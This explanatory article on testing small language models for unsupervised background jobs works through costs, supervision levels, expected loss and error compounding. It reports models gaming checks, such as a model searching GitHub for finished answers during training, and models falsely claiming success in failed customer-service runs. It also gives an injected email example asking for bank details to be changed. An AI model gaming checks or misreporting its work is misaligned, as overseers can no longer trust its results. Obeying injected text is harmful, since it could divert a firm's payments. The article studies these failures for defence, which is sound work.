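# Small language models in unsupervised background work: how to test their reliability and choose their roles

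## Small models, background work and supervision

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A small language model is one that is cheap to run. Makers sell small models mostly for repetitive work inside other software. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), the launch post for Muse Ember, lists tool calls, coding subtasks, routing, extraction and reading long documents. Users don't see much of this work, so mistakes may be noticed late or never.

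The argument for using small models in background work is that most of the work is simple. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, challenges the custom of sending every request to one large general-purpose model when the requests are comparatively simple, and outlines a procedure for moving existing software to small models. Its argument is about fit and cost, so it does not settle whether a small model does the work correctly when nobody checks it.

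A firm that buys from many suppliers might receive 500 emails a day about late deliveries, changed quantities and new prices. At two in the morning, a small model starts processing them. For each email, it opens the message, decides whether it concerns an order, extracts the supplier's name and any order number, searches the order database, picks the matching order, extracts what has changed, compares that with the existing record, and writes the update. At eight steps per email, the model performs 4,000 steps a night. In the morning, warehouse staff who haven't read the emails plan their day from the database.

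A background run is one complete attempt at a task by a model while nobody is watching it work. In this job, each email is a separate task, so a night has 500 background runs.

### Two senses of "small"

In one sense, a small model is one with few parameters, the numbers set during training that determine what a model produces. More parameters require more memory and more arithmetic per token. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) puts the usual range for small models at 1 to 12 billion parameters, with some reaching about 20 billion. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026 for anyone to download, has 30 billion, but The Indian Express (2026) calls it a small language model because it runs on a Mac or on a PC with a single consumer graphics card.

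Meta's 30-billion-parameter model fits on a consumer graphics card because it is compressed. At the common precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so the model would need about 60 gigabytes, more than a consumer card holds. Meta stored the parameters at roughly 4 bits each, which reduced this to under 20 gigabytes, and reports little or no loss on agent tasks.

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) describes another way to make a model light. The model has 24 billion parameters, many of them divided into groups called experts. Each block has 64 experts, and a routing mechanism picks four of them for each token, so the model uses only about 2 billion parameters per token. This makes the model faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because all 24 billion parameters must still be loaded. Liquid AI measured 184 tokens a second on an Apple M5 Max, a laptop chip.

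The other sense of "small" is commercial. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each sell access to a family of models that run on rented servers, and the lowest-priced model in each family is treated as the small one. These models are GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Ember. None of the companies publishes its model's parameter count. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, the documentation for the previous Luna, describes that model by its tier, as roughly the successor to an earlier line called "nano". Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* uses the words "small model" but gives no size. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Haiku 5.5 has more or fewer parameters than Muse Glimmer.

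Makers charge for hosted models per million tokens, with separate rates for input (what the model reads) and output (what it writes). The figures below are list prices from OpenAI in September 2026 and from Anthropic and Meta in November. For contrast, the last row gives the price of Anthropic's top general model, taken from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' announcements.

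| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Rate for long prompts (input / output) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.20 / $0.75 | OpenAI |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.50 / $2.50 above 100,000 tokens | Anthropic |
| Muse Ember | $0.10 | $0.50 | no separate rate given | Meta |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | same rate | TecAdmin |

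These numbers go out of date quickly. OpenAI's cheapest input fell from about a dollar per million tokens to ten cents in less than two months. On 30 July, Axios reported in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) that OpenAI was cutting the price of the previous Luna by roughly 80 percent, to 20 cents per million input tokens. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at half that input price (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026).

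If each step of the email job sends the model 3,000 tokens and gets 300 back, a night uses 12 million input tokens and 1.2 million output tokens. That costs $1.80 on any of the three small models and $144 on Claude Fable 5.2. The small models therefore cost less per night than five minutes of a clerk's time at $25 an hour. Any human checking will be by far the largest expense in the job, which makes it tempting to drop.

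The cost of a task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used, which varies between models. Most models now have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before answering. Meta, using data from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, puts the cost of Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.09 per test task at the cheapest setting shown and $0.41 at the most expensive, with the same price per token.

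### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot open an email or change a record. An agent is a language model with tools and a harness. Tools are functions that a computer can run for the model. The harness is the software that gives the model those tools, passes it results, and limits or checks what it does.

Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a guide to running that model, includes an example of how a tool is described to a model. The sample code supplies a picture of a city, asks what clothes to wear there, and describes one tool by its name (weather.get), its purpose, and its one required argument, a city name. The useful reply at this point is a request to run weather.get with the right city. The code prints the model's reply and ends.

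In a working agent, the harness then reads the request, checks its format, runs the function, adds the result to the record of the exchange, and sends the record back to the model. The model outputs either another tool request or its final answer. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of calls. In the email job, one step is one pass through this loop.

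The harness therefore determines much of what an agent can do. A model cannot delete records if its harness has no tool for deleting them, whatever text the model produces. The harness also limits how much the model can read and write. In the guide's sample settings for OpenClaw, a harness for personal agents, Muse Glimmer has a context window of 32,768 tokens and can write at most 8,192 at a time.

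Most models keep nothing between one call and the next, so the harness has to resend the earlier exchange at every step. Franzen observes that the economics of agents increasingly depend on how many calls a workflow makes and how much context it replays. In response, model makers charge less for text that their servers have already processed. Muse Ember's rate for such input is $0.004 per million tokens, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026), a twenty-fifth of the normal rate.

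### Kinds of background work

The email job is a scheduled job, which means that a clock or a pile of waiting files starts it. Nobody needs the answer within seconds, and vendors charge less for work that can wait. Anthropic takes 50 percent off work submitted in batches, which would bring the night's bill on Haiku 5.5 down to 90 cents.

Small models also do subtasks, such as searching, for larger ones. The large model plans the work, hands out pieces of it, and combines the results. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 as a "subagent" under its Fable and Opus models. Mint quotes Meta describing the same division: "Muse Wonder plans, Muse Ember handles the volume." The user talks to the large model and may never learn that a small one did the searching. The large model reads the small one's report but usually doesn't see the material it is based on.

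Condensing long conversations is a less visible task. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long session eventually exceeds that limit or becomes expensive to resend. The harness then has a model summarize the older exchanges and replaces them with the summary. Developers call this compaction, and Anthropic lists it among the uses of Haiku 5.5. If the summary omits an instruction the user gave an hour earlier, the working model no longer has that instruction, and the screen may not show that it was lost.

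A model can also work on material before anyone asks about it. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, start from the fact that a request often has two parts: a context *c*, such as a set of documents, which has been available for hours, and a query *q*, which has only just come in. Ordinarily the model receives both together and spends a budget *B* of computation on the answer *a*:

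T_B(q, c) → a

In sleep-time compute the model gets the context alone, while it would otherwise be idle. It draws inferences that a later question might need and writes a new version of the context, *c′*. When the question arrives, the model answers from *c′* with a much smaller budget *b*:

S(c) → c′, then T_b(q, c′) → a

Lin and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems, splitting each into a context and a question. The easier problems came from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school-level word problems, and the harder ones from AIME, an American competition. Models that had worked on the context in advance reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the computation when answering the question.

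The money saved depends on how many questions share a context. If a token costs *t* times as much while a user is waiting as it does in idle time, the average cost of a question is *t·b + s/N*, where *b* is the number of tokens spent on each question while the user waits, *s* is the number spent in advance, and *N* is the number of questions. Lin and colleagues set *t* at 10, because fast service can cost about ten times as much, and found that the average cost fell by a factor of up to 2.5 when ten questions shared a context. A firm that pays the same rate for both kinds of token would save less.

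The method helped least when the question was hard to predict from the context. On the word problems, the ordinary approach did slightly better when the model had a large budget at question time. OpenAI's o1, one of the models tested, improved little on the competition problems. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current ones. In the email job, a small model could write a digest of each supplier's open orders in the afternoon, ready for the night. The digest would go straight into the later prompts, so an error in it would be in the prompt for every email from that supplier.

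### Degrees of supervision

Nobody watches a background run, but a person may still intervene before its result takes effect. Most arrangements use one of four degrees of supervision.

The strictest form of supervision is step-by-step approval, in which the harness waits for a person to approve each action before taking it. The email job would need 4,000 approvals a night. At ten seconds each, they would take about eleven hours, so the job would no longer run in the background.

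If people review the result, the model finishes its run and the harness holds each update until someone has read it. Reading all 500 updates at twenty seconds each takes under three hours, but a person who has just approved 300 correct updates in a row may not read the next one closely.

In a third arrangement, a person reviews only flagged cases. The harness applies most updates immediately but sets aside those where the model reports low confidence or a validator (a program or second model that checks results) finds a problem. Sharma and Mehta recommend a version of this for tools that make payments or alter personal data, in which a person on call approves or denies any action whose measured uncertainty or risk passes a set threshold. If the harness flags one email in twenty, the clerk has 25 cases to read.

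Or there is no supervision, and every update goes in as the model wrote it.

Work is unsupervised when no person approves the steps or reviews the result before it takes effect. An audit a week later may be worth doing, but it isn't supervision, because the warehouse has already acted on the record. A check by a second model, however useful, doesn't count as supervision either. When a clerk reviews only flagged cases, the 475 emails that raise no flag are unsupervised. The danger in that arrangement is silent failure, a wrong result that the clerk never sees because neither the model nor the harness flags it.

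### Getting it right and staying within instructions

People who ask whether they can trust a model with such work are usually asking two things. One is whether it does the work correctly, such as picking the right order and copying the new delivery date accurately. The other is whether it stays within its instructions, touching only the records it should and following instructions only from people entitled to give them. For example, a supplier's email might tell the reader to replace the bank details on file. A model that picks the right order and also changes the bank details has done the work accurately but seriously overstepped its instructions.

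A model can also reach the right answer by a forbidden route. During one stage of training LFM2.5-24B-A2B, Liquid AI found the model searching a code repository's history, and public sites such as GitHub, for the finished answer to the problem it was supposed to solve. A check of the final answer alone would have passed those runs. In response, the company closed off its test environments more tightly.

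The model that does the most useful work isn't necessarily the best at resisting attacks. Hugging Face reproduces results from Muse Glimmer's release that include a test measuring useful work and successful attacks separately. Of the three models compared, Muse Glimmer did best on the work, while Google's Gemma 4 allowed the fewest successful attacks. Unsupervised work requires both abilities, so the measure that matters is the run success rate, which is the share of whole runs that end in a correct result without a forbidden action.

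The remedies also differ. The firm can protect the bank details by giving the model no tool that changes them, and that protection holds however badly the model reads an email. The firm can't use a similar restriction to stop the model from picking the wrong order, because the model has to pick an order to do its job.

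## Setting the failure rate the job can bear

Before testing any model, a firm should decide how many failures its email job can bear. Otherwise it is likely to accept whatever the cheapest model scores. Whether a 97 percent success rate is high enough depends on the consequences of the 3 percent that fail.

### Five facts about the job

Setting the rate starts with the number of runs. The email job runs 500 times a night, so a 1 percent failure rate means five wrong records every morning and about 1,800 a year.

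The cost of a failure depends on how soon someone notices it. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives an example of a silent failure, in which a model writes a database query that runs without error but groups the figures by the wrong key. In the email job, a silent failure might be a wrong delivery date. If each wrong date costs the warehouse $10 a day in wasted labor and goes unnoticed for four days, a silent failure costs $40. A flagged failure costs about $2, for the five minutes a clerk needs to fix it. These figures are assumptions, and a firm would take its own from past mistakes.

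Sometimes a model lacks the information to decide and passes the email to a clerk. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count this as reliable behavior. In a cost estimate, these emails still belong with the flagged failures, because the clerk has to do the work.

Estimates of the cost of an error can easily leave something out. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) estimate that a wrong medical diagnosis costs $333, by multiplying a typical malpractice payout, $500,000, by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, about 1 in 1,500. This covers what errors cost the doctor in court but omits the harm to patients who never sue. An estimate for the email job would have the same fault if it counted wasted labor but not lost customers.

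The firm also needs to know whether it can undo the action. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary agents that manage files, each with 80 percent accuracy. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. In the email job, the harness can keep the old value of every record so that a clerk can restore it, but restoring the record won't bring back a truck that has already left.

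The last fact is how long an error goes unnoticed. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 incidents in a personal assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. The silent failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the output found roughly 70 percent of them. Wu studied only failures that the automated checks had missed at first, so the 70 percent figure is weak evidence of how well such checks work in general. The durations are more useful. In Wu's experience, noticing a silent failure took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it. If the firm could find wrong dates in two days instead of four, each error would cost $20.

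### Errors that later runs build on

A wrong value in a database can do damage repeatedly, because it stays there and later runs use it as input, while a wrong answer shown to one person usually does its damage once. If the model attaches a new delivery date to the wrong order on Monday, Tuesday's run may compare the supplier's next email with that date.

*StateWise* (2026) tested the effect of a single bad record by comparing 150 agent tasks with a correct record in memory, with that record corrupted, and with it removed, keeping everything else the same. The corrupted record substantially reduced task completion and led to unsafe actions. Removing it reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed to finish, so deleting a suspect record only partly fixes the problem.

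These errors are also hard to spot, because the record appears to support the wrong answer. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in agents' memory. The distorted records raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97 percent of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. The increase was 68 points when the agent had no other evidence and 10 points when other records or saved images still supported the right answer. That is a good reason to keep the original email attached to each order.

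An agent can also copy its errors into new records. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a false rule drawn from one run can shape later runs, and the agent then draws more rules from those. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that performance fell further behind when an agent stored every run, and gradually recovered when it kept only the runs that passed a strict check.

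A simple adjustment covers this spread. If each silent error causes *r* further silent errors on average, and *r* is less than 1, its full cost is

c_silent(1 + r + r² + …) = c_silent / (1 − r)

If *r* is 0.5, a $40 error costs $80 in total. If *r* reaches 1, the cost keeps growing until someone cleans the database. The calculations below use $40, which assumes that errors don't spread.

### Working out the expected loss

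Let *N* be the number of runs, *p* the run success rate, which the firm will later measure over repeated trials, and *d* the share of failures that the model or the harness flags. Then

expected loss = N(1 − p)[(1 − d)·c_silent + d·c_flagged]

With 500 runs a night and a success rate of 97 percent, the email job fails 15 times. If *d* is 0.8, 12 of those failures are flagged, and a clerk fixes them for $24. The other three are silent and cost $120, five-sixths of the nightly total of $144.

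In the table, failures halve with each row down, and missed failures halve with each column to the right.

| Run success rate | 60% flagged | 80% flagged | 90% flagged | 95% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | $516 | $288 | $174 | $117 |
| 97% | $258 | $144 | $87 | $59 |
| 98.5% | $129 | $72 | $44 | $29 |

Halving the failures would cut the $144 cost by $72. Halving the misses would save slightly less, $57, because even a flagged failure costs $2. But misses may well be easier to reduce, because a programmer can write a rule that rejects delivery dates in the past, whereas the firm can't readily get a better model.

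*d* can also fall as *p* rises, because a better model may stop making the obvious mistakes that the harness used to catch but keep making the subtle ones. If *p* rises to 98 percent and the harness would have flagged all five failures that disappear, *d* falls to 0.7 and the loss drops only from $144 to $134.

A *d* of 0.8 is optimistic if the only flag is the model's admission that it failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs by eight mostly large models on simulated customer service tasks. In 36 percent of them, the model claimed to have done what the customer asked. The share was nearly half in airline and retail tasks but 3 percent in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Because telecom was the only domain with such checks, Advani doesn't claim that they caused the difference. If the email job had the same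 36 percent rate and no other checks, *d* would be at most 0.64 and the loss would be at least $235.

The harness can do much better if it has evidence. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned bad data without an error message. About 70 percent of answers were wrong when a second model judged the results without evidence, compared with 1.7 percent when a harness had evidence and withheld the suspect value. But withholding values leaves some tasks unanswered. At a fault rate of 25 percent, the system answered only 67 percent of tasks, though just 3.3 percent of its answers were wrong. The firm would have to pay someone to handle the unanswered third.

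The formula also leaves out false alarms, which are correct updates that the harness flags. Advani trained a simple classifier to find false claims of success. When it flagged the most suspicious tenth of runs, it caught 72 percent of the false claims, and half of its flags were false alarms. False claims made up about 7 percent of the runs. In the email job they would be rarer, perhaps five a night, so 50 flags might catch four of them and produce 46 false alarms. At a minute each, those false alarms would add $19 to the night's cost.

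### What human review is worth

A clerk who reads all 500 updates at twenty seconds each costs $69 a night. If the clerk catches every mistake, the firm pays that plus $30 to fix 15 failures, or $99 in all. This is less than $144, so at a 97 percent success rate the firm should pay for the review. At 99 percent there is only one silent failure a night, and catching it saves $38, which doesn't justify $69. The two arrangements cost the same when

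p = 1 − review cost / [N(1 − d)(c_silent − c_flagged)] = 1 − 69 / 3,800 ≈ 0.982

The firm now has a target of 98.2 percent, set before testing any model. This figure is based on a reviewer who catches every silent failure. If a tired clerk catches only two in three, the review is worth less and the target falls to 97.3 percent.

Using a larger model is another way to reduce losses. Zellinger and Thomson advise firms to use the most powerful model available for most meaningful work, because errors usually cost far more than computation. They tested models from 2025 or earlier on difficult mathematics problems. Models that reason before answering were worth the extra money once a mistake cost more than a cent, provided that delay didn't matter.

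Whether this advice suits the email job depends on how many failures the harness flags. Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $142 a night more than the small model. If the harness flags 80 percent of failures, the average failure costs $9.60, and the large model would have to succeed 99.96 percent of the time to pay for itself. If it flags none, every failure costs $40, and a success rate of 97.7 percent would be enough.

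### A higher standard for automation

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does on its own. When a model assists someone, that person can reject a bad suggestion before it does harm, but in automated work the model's output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system.

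In the email job, a 90 percent success rate means 50 failures a night, which cost $480 if the job runs unsupervised and $169 if a careful clerk reads every update. But the argument depends heavily on the model failing "unpredictably". If the harness could flag all 50 failures, they would cost $100, and the firm might reasonably let the other 450 updates through unread. Rabanser and colleagues don't name a success rate that would be enough for automation, and no single figure could suit every job.

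### A separate limit for severe failures

An expected-loss calculation counts one $50,000 mistake the same as 1,250 $40 mistakes. Suppose that in one run in a million, the model changes a supplier's bank details and a $50,000 payment goes to a thief. The average cost is $25 a night. The firm could offset this average cost by improving ordinary accuracy by about half a percentage point, but it would still lose $50,000 about once every five and a half years, and a small firm might not survive the first loss.

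For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint. Pan and colleagues instead estimate risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. They also point out that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. An average can mislead in such cases. A firm that has so far seen only harmless failures would calculate a low severity, even if its testers scored each one carefully.

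Engineers in dangerous industries set stricter limits for worse failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Aviation tolerates minor failures more often. For SIL 4, the strictest level of an industrial control standard, the same paper gives a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the email job would have fewer than two such failures a year. Delivery dates don't need a limit this strict.

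Bank details may well need such a limit, but an ordinary test can't show that a model meets it. A model that changes them once in 500 runs, on average, has more than a one-in-three chance of completing a 500-run test without changing them. The firm should set the limit at zero for both bank details and payments, and enforce it by withholding the tools the model would need to change bank details or make payments. Princeton University reports that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations in the customer service tests by Rabanser and colleagues.

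### People and scripts fail too

A warehouse manager might object that clerks also misread emails, and nobody holds them to 98.2 percent. Ordinary software also fails silently. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent nearly identical queries to a commercial search service. Writing a company size range as "51,200" returned 28,417 results, while "51-200" returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter, and gave no error. A conventional script could have made the same mistake. In the system Wu studied, backups to an external drive failed for 60 days, and 67 automated checks ran empty code for months while reporting no problems.

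The objection is sound, so the firm should compare the model with how it does the job now. Suppose clerks spend two minutes on each email and get 1 percent wrong, and nobody catches their mistakes at the time. Their wages cost $417 a night and their five silent errors cost $200, for a total of $617. The small model at 97 percent fails three times as often, but only three of its failures are silent. Its total cost is $146, including fees, so on these figures the firm should switch.

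The comparison also has to include severe failures. A clerk who receives new bank details by email may phone the supplier before changing anything, and the firm would have to keep that safeguard. The result also depends on the checks the firm already has. If a careful clerk already reads every update from the small model, the current cost is about $100 a night, and a model that succeeds 97 percent of the time isn't good enough to run without the clerk.

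## How errors add up over many steps

Suppose a firm tests the email job one step at a time and finds that the model gets 98 percent of steps right. Each email takes eight steps, so if one wrong step spoils an email, the model processes only about 85 percent of emails correctly. That is well below the 98.2 percent target, which applies to whole emails.

### From step accuracy to run success

Let *s* be the step accuracy, the share of single steps the model gets right, and let *n* be the number of steps in a run. If the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and nobody fixes any errors, then

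run success rate = s^n

If each of the eight steps succeeds 98 percent of the time, an email gets through all of them with probability 0.98^8, or about 0.85, so about 75 of the night's 500 emails fail. With the costs assumed earlier and 80 percent of failures flagged, those failures cost about $716 a night, more than the $617 it costs to have clerks do the whole job.

| Step accuracy | 8 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
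|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 85% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 92% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.6% | 97% | 92% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

The accuracy required at each step is the *n*th root of the target success rate for the whole run, where *n* is the number of steps. A 97 percent success rate over eight steps requires 99.6 percent accuracy at each step. The 98.2 percent target requires almost 99.8 percent, or one error in about 440 steps, and a short test can't confirm an error rate that low.

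The same formula also shows why small improvements matter. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps a model can take before its run success rate falls to a chosen level *S*:

n = ln(S) / ln(s)

A model that gets 99 percent of steps right can take 69 steps before its chance of success falls to one half, and at 99.5 percent it can take 138. That half a percentage point doubles the number of steps, yet it would be hard to detect in a test of single steps. A firm needs much better odds than one half, and at 99 percent per step the success rate falls to 97 percent after only three steps.

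### Repairing errors

The first formula treats every error as final, but a model or its harness can sometimes fix a mistake before it does harm. If *e* is the error rate per step (1 − *s*) and *r* is the share of errors that get fixed, then

run success rate = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

If each of 20 steps has a 5 percent error rate, fixing four in five errors raises the success rate of the whole job from 36 to 82 percent. In the email job, where each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, fixing the same share of errors raises the job's success rate from 85 to 97 percent. The firm would have to fix 89 percent of errors to reach 98.2 percent.

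An error counts toward *r* only if something catches and fixes it. If the harness catches 90 percent of wrong steps and a second attempt fixes 80 percent of those, *r* is 0.72 and the email job succeeds 95.6 percent of the time. That may be optimistic, because a model that misread a date once may misread it again. The formula also assumes that repairs never damage a correct step.

### Small models running algorithms

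*Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (Podstawski, 2026) measured both step accuracy and completed runs on the same tasks, so its results can be used to check the formula. Two models, Llama-3.2-1B (roughly 1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (roughly 1.5 billion), each had to carry out six standard algorithms on graphs, which are networks of points joined by links. The graphs had 20 to 30 points, so a run took about 25 steps.

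At each step, the model received a text description of the graph and of the work so far, and replied with one line giving the next action. An ordinary program carried out that action and produced the next description. To measure step accuracy, Podstawski always gave the model a correct description, even after a mistake. In the full runs, the model continued from whatever its own actions had produced.

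Without extra training, the two models completed none of 1,800 runs, and again none of 1,800 when asked to write a short rationale first. Podstawski then trained a separate small add-on for each model and algorithm, using about 22,000 example steps from 900 graphs, and tested it on 150 new graphs. In the table, "predicted" is *s^n*, calculated from each step accuracy and the average number of steps.

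| Task | Llama: step accuracy | Llama: predicted | Llama: completed | Qwen: step accuracy | Qwen: predicted | Qwen: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search (visit the nearest points first) | 99.9% | 97% | 97% | 97.0% | 46% | 95% |
| Depth-first search (follow each path to its end) | 99.8% | 96% | 96% | 97.0% | 46% | 94% |
| Coloring (give linked points different colors) | 98.8% | 73% | 80% | 99.2% | 82% | 86% |
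| Borůvka (join all points at the lowest cost) | 92.7% | 16% | 21% | 92.9% | 17% | 25% |
| Prim (the same goal by another method) | 93.9% | 21% | 41% | 87.7% | 4% | 15% |
| Dijkstra (find the shortest routes) | 83.5% | 1% | 13% | 86.7% | 3% | 17% |

The formula is right about the broad pattern. At least three-quarters of Borůvka's runs failed despite its 93 percent step accuracy. But the prediction is close only for Llama's two searches. It is too low for the other ten results, by the most for Qwen's searches.

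Podstawski's explanation is that errors can be concentrated in a few difficult graphs. In breadth-first search, Qwen made about 115 wrong steps across the 150 graphs, but only seven runs failed. The scoring probably contributed too, because it marked any step that differed from the reference action as wrong but judged the run by its final answer. In Borůvka and Prim, a model can choose the right links in a different order and still end with the right answer.

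Uneven difficulty would have the same effect in the email job. Suppose the model gets every step right on the nine emails in ten that are easy, but gets one step in five wrong on the rest. Step accuracy is still 98 percent, but the run success rate is 92 percent instead of 85. In general, if steps are independent within each task, variation in difficulty between tasks of the same length can only raise the average success rate above *s^n*.

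A firm therefore can't rank models by step accuracy alone. Llama had higher step accuracy at coloring than Qwen had at breadth-first search, yet Llama completed 80 percent of its runs and Qwen completed 95 percent. Short trial runs can also mislead. In failed runs, the first mistake came around step 4 on average in Dijkstra but around step 20 in Borůvka, so a test that stopped after ten steps would have missed most of the Borůvka failures.

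These models are tiny and old by late 2026 standards, and Podstawski tested them on the same kinds of artificial graphs they were trained on. Their scores don't predict how a current small model would handle supplier emails.

### Errors that cause more errors

A model's mistakes can also make its next steps worse. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters.

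All but the two 4-billion-parameter models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. Larger models completed more turns without a mistake, although the smaller ones had all the knowledge the task required.

Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so one wrong total didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong. To find the cause of the decline, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors in the history. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest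 that it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going.

Increasing model size solved only part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Reasoning before each answer worked better. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. It is therefore worth testing a small model at more than one reasoning effort setting before rejecting it for a long job, even though the extra tokens cost money.

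Telling models to recheck their earlier work was much less useful. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the rechecking filled their context windows, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Prompting a model to check more therefore doesn't guarantee a higher *r* in the repair formula.

Newer models can still lose accuracy as their context grows, as *Staying on Task* (2026) found when it tested eight downloadable models on repetitive tasks. The models included Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token. The test switched reasoning off where possible and otherwise used the lowest setting, so it doesn't show how the same models perform when they reason.

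The most direct evidence on work with tools comes from *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026). Nine models had to follow a hidden chain of points, using a tool at each point to discover the next. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model from OpenAI, succeeded every time on chains of two and four steps, 20 percent of the time at eight steps, and 7 percent at 16. If its error rate per step had been constant, 20 percent success at eight steps would imply 45 percent at four, rather than the 100 percent observed. Tests limited to four-step tasks would therefore not have revealed how often the model failed on longer ones.

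Some of Mittal's results look noisy. Qwen2.5-7B scored 7 percent at four steps but 33 percent at 16, which is hard to explain unless the samples were small. Across the study's long runs, step accuracy fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. This drop is consistent with self-conditioning, but wrong values carried forward may account for part of it. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) found a similar pattern with eight models on 120 tasks. Success was 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest, though the longest tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

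The evidence conflicts on whether shortening the history given to the model helps. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma3 12B did better when given only its most recent turns, but Mittal found that success fell faster with a shortened history. A likely reason is that a running total needs only the latest value, while Mittal's shortened version removed some of the model's earlier working. In the email job, the harness can safely drop Monday's first email before the model starts the second, but it must keep the order number between steps 5 and 8.

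### Time horizons

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing jobs, because one step may be a database search and another an hour of debugging. The research organization METR uses human working time instead. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and its 80 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80 percent. Neither figure measures how long the agent can work.

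If an agent fails at a constant rate per minute of human working time, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the 50 percent horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model, in which *h* works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80 percent horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon should be about a seventieth of it.

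Claude Opus 4.5, a large Anthropic model from 2025, didn't fit this pattern. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, its 50 percent horizon on METR's original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, the 80 percent horizon would have been 93 minutes.

The ratio varies between studies. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80 percent horizons a sixth to a quarter as long as 50 percent horizons. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates human completion times from model performance, got about a third, close to Ord's prediction. The figures for Opus 4.5 are also uncertain, because METR had few long tasks to test it on. METR (2026) has since re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and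 most changed modestly.

A firm might still want to use such figures to predict success on short tasks. A clerk needs two minutes for a supplier email, so a model with a horizon of nearly five hours ought to handle it easily. The table below shows Opus 4.5's predicted success on short tasks under three curves. The constant-rate curve uses only the 50 percent horizon. The other two, which also pass through the 80 percent horizon, are the log-logistic curve that METR uses, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), and the Weibull curve, exp(−(t/c)^k), in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task.

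| Curve | Predicted success on two-minute tasks | Failures in 500 emails | Predicted 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 99.5% | 2 | 4 minutes |
| Log-logistic | 95% | 26 | 7 seconds |
| Weibull | 94% | 31 | 2.5 seconds |

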